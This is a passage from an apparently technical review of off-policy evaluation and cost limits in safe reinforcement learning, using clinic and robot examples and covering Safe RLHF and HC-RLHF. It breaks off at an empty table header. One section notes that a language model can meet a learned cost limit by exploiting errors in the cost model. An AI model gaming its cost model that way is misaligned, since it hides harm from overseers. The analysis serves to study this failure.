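When overlap was weak, a correct restriction cut the standard deviation by 45% with equal weights and by 60% with efficient weights. Without the restriction, the confidence intervals were too narrow and contained the true value less often than they should have, even with exact ratios.

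Van der Laan and colleagues also applied the method to a real trial of a health app, in which 287 participants received random prompts about activity or diet up to four times a day. They evaluated a policy of sending more activity prompts to people who had recently been inactive. The estimated difference between this policy and the trial's own had a standard error of 0.210 with a linear restriction and 0.734 with a flexible alternative that used fitted Q evaluation and a neural network for the visitation ratios. Both intervals included zero. For the new policy's own value, the restricted interval was 87.6 to 94.1 and the flexible one was 87.8 to 93.3, so the restriction did not improve precision. This second comparison is the relevant one here because a cost limit applies to a policy's own cost.

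### The projected cost is not always the true cost

Van der Laan and colleagues allow the restriction to be wrong. When it is, their estimator targets a projection, which is the member of the restricted class whose average one-step errors, squared and averaged over the log, are smallest. The confidence interval is then valid in large samples for the projected cost, which is the cost this function predicts for the target policy. Chen and colleagues proposed a related efficient method in 2025, but van der Laan and colleagues note that it requires a correct restriction.

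The clinic example shows why this distinction matters for a cost limit. Suppose the restricted class contains only functions that ignore the dose. The best such function for the log is a constant harm rate of 0.038, which is therefore the projected cost. The projected ratio is 1 for every patient, so the estimator reduces to the harm rate in the log, even if the clinic knows the importance ratios exactly. Its 95% interval runs from 0.026 to 0.050, as in the first section. Such intervals are valid for the projected cost but almost never contain the true cost of 0.11. Ordinary DR with the same cost model would average 0.11.

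The estimator includes an extra correction for a wrong restriction. This correction makes inference about the projected cost accurate, but it does not move the estimate towards the true cost.

The gap between the two costs is again a product. One factor is the part of the true cost-to-go that the restricted class cannot express, and the other is the part of the visiting ratio that it cannot express. In the clinic, the true harm rates differ from 0.038 by 0.162 and −0.018, and the importance ratios differ from 1 by 4 and −0.444. Averaging the products over the log gives

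0.1 × 4 × 0.162 + 0.9 × 0.444 × 0.018 = 0.072

which is exactly the difference between 0.110 and 0.038. The gap is zero if the class can express either function fully, and small if it nearly expresses both.

The choice of record weights also changes the projected cost when the restriction is wrong.

| Weight on each record | Projected cost, dose-blind class |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.038 |
| Inverse of the outcome's variance | 0.022 |
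| Importance ratio | 0.110 |

The weights that are most efficient under a correct restriction give the worst estimate here. Outcomes vary most at the high dose, so these weights give the least influence to high-dose patients, who matter most for the limit. The same can happen wherever dangerous actions have more variable costs than safe ones.

Van der Laan and colleagues' simulations with a wrong restriction likewise report how often the interval contained the projected cost, which averaged 93.5% across 18 settings with the better of two fitting methods. That is good coverage of the projected cost, but it does not measure how often the interval contained the true cost. An upper bound for a cost limit would have to add an allowance for the gap between the two costs. The analyst can calculate that allowance only with information about the true cost-to-go that the restricted model leaves out.

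## How a wrong cost model makes a violated limit look satisfied

A restricted cost model can produce an interval that is valid for a cost other than the true one. Other models understate harm because the logged data omit a relevant variable or contain no violations, because training and selection favour low estimates, or because the recorded cost is a proxy for the harm. Importance weighting corrects a model using the differences between logged and predicted costs, so it can correct only errors that appear in those differences.

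### Pooled groups and missing variables

The dose-blind model pools a few high-dose patients, who face a high risk, with many low-dose patients. Importance weighting corrects this error because the log contains both doses, so the DR estimate equals the true cost of 0.11 on average.

The repair can fail if the missing variable also influenced the behaviour policy's choices. Suppose a fifth of the clinic's patients are frail. The high dose harms 80% of frail patients and 5% of the others, so its average harm rate is still 0.20. The low dose harms 2% of both groups. The doctors notice frailty but don't record it, and they give the high dose to only 2% of frail patients, compared with 12% of the others. One patient in ten in the log still gets the high dose, but only 4% of those patients are frail, so their harm rate is 0.08 instead of 0.20.

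The target policy ignores frailty and gives half of all patients the high dose, so its true cost is still 0.11. The usual ratios of 5 and 0.56 give an average estimate of 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.05, with either importance sampling or DR. The average weight is 1, as it should be, and more records only narrow the interval around 0.05.

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same recorded features, the choice of action gives no further information about who will come to harm. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, make the same assumption for missing survey data but consider it unrealistic in many applications, although doubly robust methods depend on it.

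A log that stores the probability of each decision avoids the problem. If software had chosen the doses and saved the probabilities it used, the ratio would be 25 for a frail high-dose patient and about 4.2 for any other high-dose patient. The estimate would then average 0.11 even if the log did not include frailty. But with 1,000 records, its standard error would be about 0.046, because only about four frail patients would have received the high dose.

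### Logs with few or no violations

If a log contains no accidents, as happens more than half the time in the hazard example, a model fitted to it predicts a cost of zero. Every logged cost is also zero, so the model makes no errors on the log, and the doubly robust correction is zero whatever the weights.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline with Limited Violation Data* that careful data collection produces such logs. When a robot is about to hit an obstacle, someone stops it, so the last recorded state satisfies the constraint even though the robot's momentum would have carried it into a collision. Xue and colleagues call these states safe but infeasible, because no action from there can prevent a violation.

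Records of violations can also be lost after they are logged. Suppose half of the clinic's harmed patients move to a hospital and their records go with them. Importance sampling on the remaining records then gives an average estimate of about 0.056, half the true cost, and DR with the dose-blind model gives nearly the same. The average weight is about 0.96, which is within one standard error of 1 for a log of 1,000 records.

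PROCO, the method that Xue and colleagues propose, replaces the missing violations with knowledge expressed in words:

1. Train several dynamics models on the log.
2. Give a language model a description of the state variables and the constraint, and ask it to write a cost function stricter than the constraint, so that states close to a violation also count as unsafe.
3. Check that the function flags every one of a small set of known violations, at most 100, and that it flags an acceptable share of the safe log. If it fails, report the results to the language model and ask for another version.
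4. Simulate short episodes from logged states, adding noise to the actions, and keep only the episodes that reach an unsafe state.
5. Learn from these episodes and the relabelled log which states lead to a violation, assuming the worst next state that any of the dynamics models predicts.

An existing offline algorithm then uses the result to train a policy. Xue and colleagues tested three such algorithms on 17 simulated robot tasks after removing all unsafe data from the logs. They ran the trained policies in the simulator and counted a task as safe if the average normalised cost was at most 1.

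| Algorithm | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO | Average cost, alone | Average cost, with PROCO | Average reward, alone | Average reward, with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 | 8 | 6.99 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 | 12 | 4.96 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 | 15 | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

This is good evidence that outside knowledge can make a policy safer when the log contains almost no violations, though with considerably less reward. However, the known violations may have mattered, because policies became less safe when Xue and colleagues dropped both checks on the language model's function, one against known violations and the other against the safe log.

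PROCO deliberately overstates the danger of some states, disturbs the policy's actions and discards simulated episodes without a violation. It does not estimate the constraint cost, and because of these steps, the share of violations in its simulated data is not an estimate of how often the target policy would cause one.

The method also needs dynamics models that can predict dangerous states. A model that has learned how a robot moves can extend its path beyond a boundary that the robot never crossed in the log. Xue and colleagues assume in one theorem that the true next state is always among the models' predictions, but they admit that this is rarely true in practice. The assumption fails completely for the count-based model in the hazard example, which never predicts a crash after an accident-free log, so even a perfect written description of a crash would not help. Longer simulated episodes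 made policies somewhat less safe in the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn.

### Estimates that sink during training

Many algorithms train a policy using a critic, a learned estimate of the cost-to-go. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* why a critic's estimates tend to be too low. Picking the lowest of several noisy estimates favours underestimates. Bootstrapping then passes this bias back through the episode, because each regression uses earlier estimates as its targets.

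Small errors at each step can add up to hide a violated limit. Suppose the hazard example has two equally dangerous actions, and each regression adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each action's estimate. The lower of the two estimates is then too low by 0.0056 on average. The regression for the previous step is fitted to that lower estimate, so it carries the bias back and adds its own. After 20 steps the total bias is about 0.10, so a true cost of 0.18 is estimated at about 0.08, which is within the limit of 0.10.

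Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, note that in constrained learning the policy maximises estimated return minus a penalty on estimated cost, so it moves towards actions with overestimated returns and underestimated costs. They study learners that can still collect data, and report that underestimated costs often lead these learners to break their limits when they reuse data from earlier policies. If the log is fixed, it may not contain the action with the lowest estimated cost.

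Fitted Q evaluation of a fixed policy averages over the policy's actions and takes no minimum, so it does not create this bias itself. But if the analyst trained the policy on the same log, the policy already tends to choose actions whose costs are, by chance, too low in that log.

Importance weighting corrects the bias on average if separate records contain these actions. The costs in those records will be higher than the critic predicts, and DR will add the weighted difference, though with a lot of noise in long episodes. For actions that the behaviour policy never took, DR has no difference to add, so it keeps the critic's extrapolated value.

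Keeping the new policy close to the behaviour policy limits extrapolation. Guo and colleagues prove a bound for this case:

J_c(π) ≤ J_c(b) + ( c_max + γA ) √(2ε) / (1 − γ)²

Here c_max is the largest cost per step, and ε limits how much the two policies can differ in any state, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. A is the largest amount, in any state, by which the behaviour policy's actions cost more on average than those of π. Guo and colleagues say the result guarantees that the learned policy is at least as safe as the behaviour policy, but the second term allows it to be less safe. With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1, A = 0 and ε = 0.01, that term is about 1,400, although the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100.

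### Choosing the policy with the lowest estimate

An unbiased estimator can also mislead an analyst who uses it to choose among policies. With 1,000 clinic records and the dose-blind model, DR has a standard error of 0.0216. Suppose the clinic compares 20 policies that each have a true cost of 0.11, and the errors in their estimates are independent. The lowest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected lowest estimate is

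0.11 − 1.87 × 0.0216 ≈ 0.07

At least one of the 20 estimates is almost certain to be below the limit of 0.10. Requiring a 95% upper bound below the limit helps, but not enough, because at least one of the 20 policies passes that test about 30% of the time, even though a single policy of this kind passes only about 2% of the time.

Cost estimates for policies evaluated on the same patients share some of their errors, which weakens the effect. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the lowest is expected to be about 0.08, still well within the limit. Searching over thousands of policies strengthens the effect again.

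Importance weighting cannot correct this bias on the log used for the search, because each of the 20 estimates is already unbiased. It can even increase the bias, because policies that differ most from the behaviour policy have the noisiest weighted estimates, and the noisiest estimates are the most likely to be the lowest. If ten of the policies had a standard error of 0.01 and the other ten 0.04, the lowest estimate would average about 0.095 in the first group and 0.05 in the second.

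A flexible search can exploit the weights. Suppose the clinic's records are detailed enough to identify each patient, and the search finds a policy that gives every harmed patient the dose they did not receive. Each harmed patient has a weight of zero, so the importance sampling estimate is exactly zero whatever the policy's true cost. The DR estimate with the dose-blind model is about 0.004.

The clinic can fix this by evaluating only its chosen policy on new records, in which case the estimate again averages 0.11. But the problem returns if the clinic tests many policies in turn, even with new records each time. If it tests 20 policies with true costs just above the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

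### When the model and the ratios are both wrong

In the clinic, a dose-blind model and an overstated logging probability together gave a DR estimate of 0.068. Errors in both the model and the logging probability can also turn a cautious overestimate of cost into a dangerous underestimate. Suppose the model puts high-dose harm at 0.40, twice the true rate, and is right about the low dose. It predicts a cost of 0.21, and the clinic would reject the policy. If the analyst believes that doctors gave the high dose to one patient in 20, when they gave it to one in ten, the ratio for that dose is 10 instead of 5. DR then subtracts twice the model's error and averages 0.01. The analyst could detect this particular mistake because the weights would average about 1.47 instead of 1.

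*Demystifying Double Robustness* contains the best-known warning about such combinations. Kang and Schafer simulated a population whose average outcome is 210, with half of the outcomes missing, and tried to estimate that average. This is equivalent to an off-policy problem with one decision, where a missing outcome corresponds to an action the behaviour policy did not take.

Four hidden variables determine both the outcome and the chance of observing it. The analyst sees only distorted versions of them, such as an exponential of the first, and fits an ordinary linear model for the outcome and a logistic model for the probability of observing it. Both models are wrong, but they appear to fit well in a sample of 200. The outcome model explains 81% of the variance, its errors show no obvious pattern, and a standard check of the logistic model finds no problem. Each wrong model's fitted values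 correlate at about 0.9 with those of the correct model.

The table shows the errors over 1,000 simulated samples.

| | Root mean squared error, 200 units | Root mean squared error, 1,000 units | Median absolute error, 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone, wrong | 3.26 | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Normalised weights alone, wrong | 8.35 | 12.10 | 2.80 |
| DR, only the outcome model wrong | 3.28 | 1.75 | 1.02 |
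| DR, only the weights wrong | 2.48 | 1.49 | 0.80 |
| DR, both wrong | 12.96 | 157.21 | 5.32 |

The doubly robust (DR) estimator works well when one of its two models is wrong. When both are wrong, it does worse than either simple method, and more data make it worse still. This is because a larger sample is more likely to include a unit with a tiny estimated probability, and so a very large weight. The average DR estimate from 1,000 units was 21 below the true value, compared with 0.84 below for the outcome model alone. If the outcome were a safety cost, an underestimate like this could make a violated limit look satisfied. *Rescuing double robustness* (2025) attributes such failures to the product of the two models' errors.

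Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, reply that the simulation suits the outcome model unusually well. The hidden variables predict the outcome almost perfectly, and a straight line fitted to the observed units happens to extend well to the missing ones. When Robins and colleagues hid the observed outcomes and revealed the missing ones, every DR estimator Kang and Schafer had considered beat the outcome model in both bias and mean squared error.

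They also argue that the extreme weights were a known hazard, and that some forms of DR handle them much better. In their own runs with both parts wrong and 1,000 units, ordinary DR had a root mean squared error of 84. Kang and Schafer reported 157, and Robins and colleagues warn that 1,000 repetitions are too few to measure errors with such a skewed distribution. Normalising the weights, as WDR does, reduced the error to 14. Using the weights to fit the outcome model, and then using its predictions, reduced it to 3.3. The ordinary outcome model was still the most accurate, at 1.7.

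Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, place the exchange within a longer disagreement between a "likelihood-oriented" school and a "weighting-based" one. Both sides agree that nobody should trust ordinary DR when the weights are estimated and extreme, which is the important point for a cost limit. Robins and colleagues add that analysts usually cannot tell from the data whether a particular problem favours the outcome model. They advise the analyst either to make no estimate, which leaves a clinic with no basis for accepting the policy, or to vary both models and report how much the answer changes.

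Known logging probabilities remove this danger for estimators with cumulative ratios, but not for double reinforcement learning, which relies on estimated ratios.

### When the recorded cost is not the harm

All the estimators so far treat the logged cost as the truth. Often it is a proxy, such as a complaint, an automated reading of medical notes or a score from another model. Let c be the real harm and c̃ the recorded label. DR compares the cost model with c̃, so even with exact ratios, full coverage and unlimited data it converges to the average label under the target policy. The remaining error is

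E_π[ c̃ − c ]

Neither the cost model nor the ratios appear in this expression, so no reweighting of the labels can reveal the gap.

Suppose the clinic's software reads patients' notes and finds 90% of harm at the low dose but only half at the high dose, because damage at that dose often appears after the patient has gone home. The label is right for 98.8% of patients in the log. The labelled harm rate is 0.018 at the low dose and 0.10 at the high dose, so the DR estimate averages 0.059 for the target policy. With 1,000 records and an accurate model of the labels, a typical 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.09, so the clinic accepts a policy whose true cost is 0.11.

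Language-model training now relies on learned costs of this kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that score well on a model of human preferences. In 2023 Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness. It fits a reward model to the helpfulness judgements and a cost model to the harmfulness judgements, then maximises average reward while keeping the average cost score at or below zero. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and there is only one decision.

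Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the trained language model meets its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a final test, in a method called HC-RLHF. The method divides the prompts into two sets and trains the language model on one under a stricter version of the limit, partly to allow for the many comparisons made during training. The language model then answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper confidence bound on the average score. The method returns the language model only if this bound is at or below zero.

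Under the theorem, HC-RLHF has at most a δ probability of returning a language model whose average learned score C exceeds the limit. The guarantee therefore covers harm only to the extent that C measures it. It also requires that the scores be independent, that their average be normally distributed (a reasonable approximation for large samples), and that prompts in use resemble those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests and that rare prompts may become common.

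The way the cost model learns raises a further difficulty. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the more harmful one, and it models the probability of that label as

P( y_1 more harmful than y_2 ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( C(x, y_2) − C(x, y_1) ) )

The fit to the comparisons depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. The comparisons therefore do not determine what a score of zero means. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push harmful responses to higher scores and harmless ones to lower scores, but HC-RLHF leaves these terms out, so a limit of zero on its average score does not correspond to a fixed amount of harm.

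Even if the score is perfectly calibrated, a language model can meet a limit on its average score while some of its responses are seriously harmful. If one response in ten scores 8 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.1, so the model passes.

HC-RLHF avoids the usual problems of off-policy evaluation because the language model being tested writes its own answers. The test therefore needs no importance ratios and has no gap in its coverage of responses. Held-out prompts guard against a language model that does well only on the training prompts, but not against one that has learned to exploit errors in the cost model. Among 20 equally harmful responses to a prompt, the cost model scores the lowest one too low by almost two standard deviations of its error, if its errors are independent. Scoring that response again with the same cost model gives the same error.

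The experiments have the same limitation because Chittepu and colleagues defined "unsafe" by the learned score. By that definition, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe language model in 30 trials with δ = 0.1. They also tested stricter limits, down to −12, in a single trial each. By the same score, HC-RLHF met all five limits and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The test as printed in the paper omits the limit and compares the average with zero, so it matches the theorem only when the limit is zero.

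Some evidence comes from outside the cost model. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. This suggests a real improvement, but the comparison does not establish how often either model causes harm.

### Training without off-policy evaluation

Because an estimate can be too low for so many reasons, some researchers prefer to keep off-policy evaluation out of training. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) object to methods that need a new cost estimate in every round, such as that of Le and colleagues. They argue that the estimates are unstable, that their errors can compound from round to round, and that repeated evaluation takes too much computation.

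Chemingui and colleagues' method, O3SRL, subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward and trains an ordinary offline learning algorithm on the result. A bandit algorithm chooses the penalty from a short list, typically of five, and learns by trial which to favour, so the method doesn't use a cost estimate. It trains for ten steps after each choice. They tested it on eight simulated robot tasks with a strict cost limit. It was the only one of nine methods whose average cost met the limit on every task, while the next best met it on six.

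At least one training run violated the limit even though the average cost was below it. On one drone task, the mean cost over three runs was 0.68 of the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Costs cannot be negative, so two runs must have had costs close to zero and the third about twice the limit.

The method still depends on learned values. The offline algorithm trains a critic by bootstrapping, and the bandit algorithm needs an estimate of reward minus penalty, which the convergence theorem assumes is right on average. The theorem also applies to a mixture of the policies from all rounds, but the experiments return only the last policy. If half of the policies have a constraint cost of 0.02 and the other half 0.18, the mixture meets a limit of 0.10 but the last policy may not.

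Chemingui and colleagues showed that their policies were safe by running each one for 20 episodes in a simulator. A hospital that cannot run a trial would finish training with no cost estimate to compare with its limit.

Their objection is still sound as it applies to training. If an estimate guides every round, the search can exploit it, and repeated use makes its errors harder to detect. An analyst who leaves the estimate out of training can reserve part of the log for a single evaluation of the finished policy. That evaluation avoids the selection bias, but it still needs coverage, correct ratios and a recorded cost that measures the harm.

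## Upper bounds on cost from model ensembles and uncertainty penalties

An analyst who suspects that a model underestimates cost can raise its predictions wherever it may be wrong. If the increase is always large enough to cover the model's error, the raised prediction is an upper bound on the constraint cost, and a policy whose bound is within the limit is safe to accept. It is difficult to measure how wrong the model may be using only the log.

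### From a penalty to an upper bound

By the cost simulation lemma, the true cost is at most the simulated cost plus B times the distance between the true and learned transitions, added up over the steps of a simulated episode. B is the largest possible remaining cost. The distance is unknown, but suppose the analyst has a function u(s, a) that is at least as large as the distance for every state and action. Then

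J_c(π) ≤ Ê_π[ Σ_t ( c_t + B u(s_t, a_t) ) ]

The right-hand side is the simulated cost when each step costs c + Bu instead of c, so the analyst can compute the bound by running the simulator with these penalised costs. A planner can also search for a policy whose penalised cost is at most d, and any policy it finds also has a true cost of at most d.

Ma and colleagues built their method, Conservative and Adaptive Penalty (CAP), on the discounted version. If no step costs more than c_max, the remaining cost is never above β = c_max / (1 − γ), and the penalised cost of a step is c + γβu. For a model that estimates transition probabilities by counting, they give an explicit penalty:

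u(s, a) = √( |S| / (8 n(s, a)) × ln( 4 |S| |A| / δ ) )

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n(s, a) is the number of times the log contains action a in state s. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that meets the limit under the penalised cost also meets it in the real environment.

The guarantee holds for every policy at once because the theorem bounds the errors in the transition probabilities, which are the same whichever policy the analyst evaluates. An analyst can therefore search thousands of policies on one log and keep the guarantee, whereas a confidence interval designed for a single policy would no longer be valid after such a search.

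The price is a very large penalty. Take 10 states, 4 actions, 1,000 visits to each pair of state and action, a discount factor of 0.9, costs between 0 and 1 per step, and 95% confidence. Then

u = √( 10/8,000 × ln 3,200 ) ≈ 0.100

γβu = 0.9 × 10 × 0.100 ≈ 0.90 per step

total penalty = 0.90 / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 9.0

The largest possible total cost is 10. After 40,000 records, a policy that never incurs a cost in the simulator still has an upper bound of 9.0. Reducing the penalty to 1 would take about 82,000 visits to each state-action pair, or 3.3 million records in total.

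Statistical caution is only part of the reason. If all ten next states were equally likely, the actual distance after 1,000 visits would typically be about 0.038. Even a penalty based on that distance would total 3.4, because the bound assumes that each error moves probability from the safest possible future to the most dangerous one.

### CAP's practical penalty

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty can be so large that no policy satisfies the penalised limit. In practice they replace it with κ/√n(s, a), where κ sets the degree of caution. Counting visits is impossible when states are continuous, so they instead multiply κ by a measure taken from neural networks. For a simulated running robot, the measure is the largest standard deviation that any of five networks predicts for the next state. For a racing game with image input, it is the disagreement between several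 networks' predictions.

CAP then tunes κ by running each new policy π_k in the real environment and measuring its cost:

κ_(k+1) = max( 0, κ_k + α ( J_c(π_k) − d ) )

The next policy becomes more cautious if the measured cost is above the limit and less cautious if it is below. The learning rate α controls the size of the change. In the larger tasks, the measured cost comes from a single episode.

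J_c(π_k) cannot be measured from a fixed log. Using the model's own estimate instead would let κ fall towards zero just when the penalty was most needed, because the estimate would stay below the limit if the model underestimated cost. Ma and colleagues leave the offline case to future work.

In their 100 random gridworlds, they counted how many of the 30 policies chosen during training broke the true limit. The average was 10.2 without a penalty, 6.0 with κ fixed at 0.01, 0.7 with κ fixed at 0.1, and zero with the adaptive version. They say this confirms the theorem, but at 95% confidence the theorem's penalty for a gridworld of this size would be about 90 times the largest fixed penalty they tried. In the appendix, they also attribute the adaptive version's high initial returns to first policies that may break the limit, which is hard to reconcile with a count of zero. The experiment is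 better evidence for tuning the penalty on real costs than for the theorem.

The table shows the results for the two larger tasks. Returns and costs are averages over the last ten training episodes, and violations are episodes that broke the limit at any time during training.

| κ | Robot: return | Robot: cost (limit 152) | Robot: violations in 100 episodes | Racing: return | Racing: cost (limit 0) | Racing: violations in 200 episodes |
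|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |

For the robot, κ = 0.1 gives a policy that is too fast and κ = 1 gives a safe one. An analyst with only logged data would have to choose between them without seeing the measured costs.

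### Disagreement between dynamics models

Most recent methods measure uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of models trained from different random starting points or on different resamples of the log. Their predictions tend to agree where the log has many records and differ where the models extrapolate. The standard deviation of these predictions, σ(s, a), replaces u in the penalised cost.

A cruder version uses a threshold. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes MOReL, which treats a state-action pair as unknown if the models' predictions differ by more than a set amount. The simulated episode then moves permanently to a state called HALT, which has a large negative reward. To check a cost limit, an analyst could give HALT the largest possible remaining cost.

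*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that ensemble variance can also mix the environment's own randomness with the lack of knowledge it is meant to measure. CAP's penalty for the running robot has this problem, because a predicted standard deviation measures how random the next state looks. A noisy state is therefore penalized even when the log covers it well, and a state can get a low penalty because its rare accident never appeared in the log.

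Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, set out when disagreement does give a valid bound. They define a set of plausible environments, containing all dynamics that stay within w standard deviations of the ensemble's mean prediction in every state. If the true dynamics belong to this set, then the highest cost of a policy over the whole set is at least its true cost. Finding that highest cost is intractable, so they prove that a penalised cost is higher still:

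c + λ ‖σ(s, a)‖, where λ = C γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √m) w / σ_noise

C is an upper bound on the cost per step, m is the number of state variables, and σ_noise is the standard deviation of the environment's noise. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, m = 4, w = 2 and σ_noise = 0.1, λ is about 5,900. A disagreement of 0.001 would then add 5.9 to the cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1, so this bound is as loose as CAP's.

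The theorem also assumes that the dynamics are smooth, with known limits on how fast they change, and that the noise is Gaussian. An accident that happens without warning once in 100 steps fits neither assumption.

The SOOPER algorithm uses the bound at run time. It starts with a cautious policy that the theorem assumes is safe. It follows a new policy only while the cost so far, plus the pessimistic cost of taking the next action and then switching to the cautious policy, stays below the limit. The analyst therefore doesn't have to certify the new policy in advance.

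SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training in five simulated tasks where the cautious policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. It also did so on a real remote-controlled race car, where it roughly doubled the reward over five runs. In another test, Wendl and colleagues trained the cautious policy offline on 2 million logged transitions with an uncertainty penalty. The resulting policies met the limit, which is encouraging for offline penalties, although the researchers established this by running the policies.

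### How large the disagreement should be

An uncertainty penalty has to be large in the right places, and it has to be large enough. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested both properties on a published model of a four-legged robot. The model comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which trains policies in simulation and penalises them when five predictors disagree. Singh compared this disagreement with the model's actual errors on 20 recorded stretches of 400 steps each.

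Ensemble disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, but its size was badly miscalibrated. If the spread were an accurate standard deviation of Gaussian errors, 68% of errors would fall within it. The table shows what Singh found.

| Steps predicted | Errors within one standard deviation | Factor needed to reach 68% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 6.6 |
| 100 | 4.6% | 31 |

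The five predictors share 89% of their parameters, so they make most of the same mistakes. The published code also feeds their average prediction back to all of them at each step, which stops their differences from building up. Feeding each predictor its own predictions instead raised the 100-step figure from 4.6% to 33%. In a separate comparison on models that Singh trained, fully independent networks about halved the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps.

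Rescaling the spread separately for each prediction length brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to 68%. But at 100 steps, only 84% of errors were within two standard deviations, compared with 95% for a Gaussian distribution, because large errors were more common. An upper bound on cost depends on these large errors. On episodes that a model had not seen in training, rescaling passed only 72 of 180 checks.

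Singh studied one robot walking on flat ground and trained no policies, so the factors may not apply elsewhere. Such penalties may still help in training, where a good ranking can steer a policy away from unfamiliar states, but a cost limit requires penalties of the right magnitude. Rescaling them on logged episodes cannot guarantee this magnitude, because the target policy may visit states where the errors are larger.

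Rescaling of this kind does not detect an error that every model shares. If the clinic in the dosing example used an ensemble of dose-blind models, they would all predict a harm rate close to 0.038, and their small spread would not reveal that the true cost is 0.11.

### Pessimistic cost critics

An ensemble can also consist of cost critics. Guo and colleagues train several critics on the log and raise their average by a multiple of their standard deviation:

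q̂_upper(s, a) = mean of q̂_i(s, a) + k × standard deviation of q̂_i(s, a)

DRCORL compares the resulting cost with the limit to decide whether the next training step should increase reward, reduce cost or balance the two. The paper calls q̂_upper an upper confidence bound, but the method does not link k to the probability that the bound holds.

In tests on four simulated robots with speed limits, DRCORL's measured costs were between 0 and 0.89 times the limit, and it was the only one of seven methods to meet the limit on all four. Its average reward was also high, at 0.79 on a scale where 1 is the best episode in the log. The method also keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy and separately pushes the critics' estimates upward, so we cannot tell from these results how much the ensemble contributed.

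*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest of four critics' predictions and describes this as a heuristic. If the critics' errors were independent and equally likely to be high or low, all four predictions would be too low in one case out of 16. If the errors were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, this would happen in one case out of five. Critics trained on the same log have correlated errors because the same chance outcomes in the log affect all of them.

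Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, raise the critics' values for particular actions instead of relying on disagreement. Their method, FASP, works as follows:

1. Label each logged state and action as unsafe if a cost follows it within a chosen number of steps.
2. Train a generative model to produce new pairs of states and actions, and a classifier to recognise the unsafe ones.
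3. Use the generative model to produce unfamiliar pairs as well, which are those it reconstructs poorly.
4. Train the cost critics on the log while pushing their average value for the unsafe and unfamiliar pairs above a threshold.

On nine simulated tasks, FASP's measured cost never exceeded 0.21 times the limit. Its average reward was 0.72, compared with 0.56 for the best other method whose average cost met the limit. The number of steps in the labelling rule mattered greatly, as the results for three tasks show. Each cell gives the reward, then the cost as a multiple of the limit.

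| Steps ahead | CarCircle | PointGoal2 | AntVelocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03, 2.40 | 0.97, 4.50 | 1.21, 2.66 |
| 6 | 1.00, 0.89 | 0.83, 1.13 | 0.89, 1.22 |
| 14 | 0.67, 0.02 | 0.86, 0.46 | 0.83, 0.07 |
| 32 | 0.53, 0.00 | 0.29, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 |

Looking six steps ahead was enough in CarCircle but not in the other two tasks. As with CAP's κ, these figures come from running the policies, so an analyst who has only logged data could not use them to choose the setting.

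Tao and colleagues also prove that a strong enough push raises the critics above the threshold. The proof divides by how often each pair appears in the log, so it does not cover pairs that never appear, which need protection most. Because the training deliberately distorts the critics, their output is no longer an estimate of constraint cost.

### Ensembles and the hazard example

In the hazard example, a bootstrap ensemble of count-based models fails when the log contains no accident, which happens more than half the time with 60 visits. Every resample of such a log also contains no accident, so every model predicts an accident probability of zero. Because the predictions are identical, the penalty and the supposed upper bound on cost are both zero. MOReL's HALT state does not help, since it also depends on disagreement between the models.

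The log contains 60 records of this state, all harmless, so neural networks would also learn to predict no harm there.

With one accident in the log, the models' estimates differ because about 36% of the resamples leave the accident out. But the analyst would already reject the policy using the plain count model, without any penalty. The ensemble therefore changes no decision with 60 visits. It helps with 300 visits, where after one accident the analyst would accept the policy under the plain model but reject it with the penalty.

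| Rule for accepting the policy | False acceptance, 60 visits | False acceptance, 300 visits |
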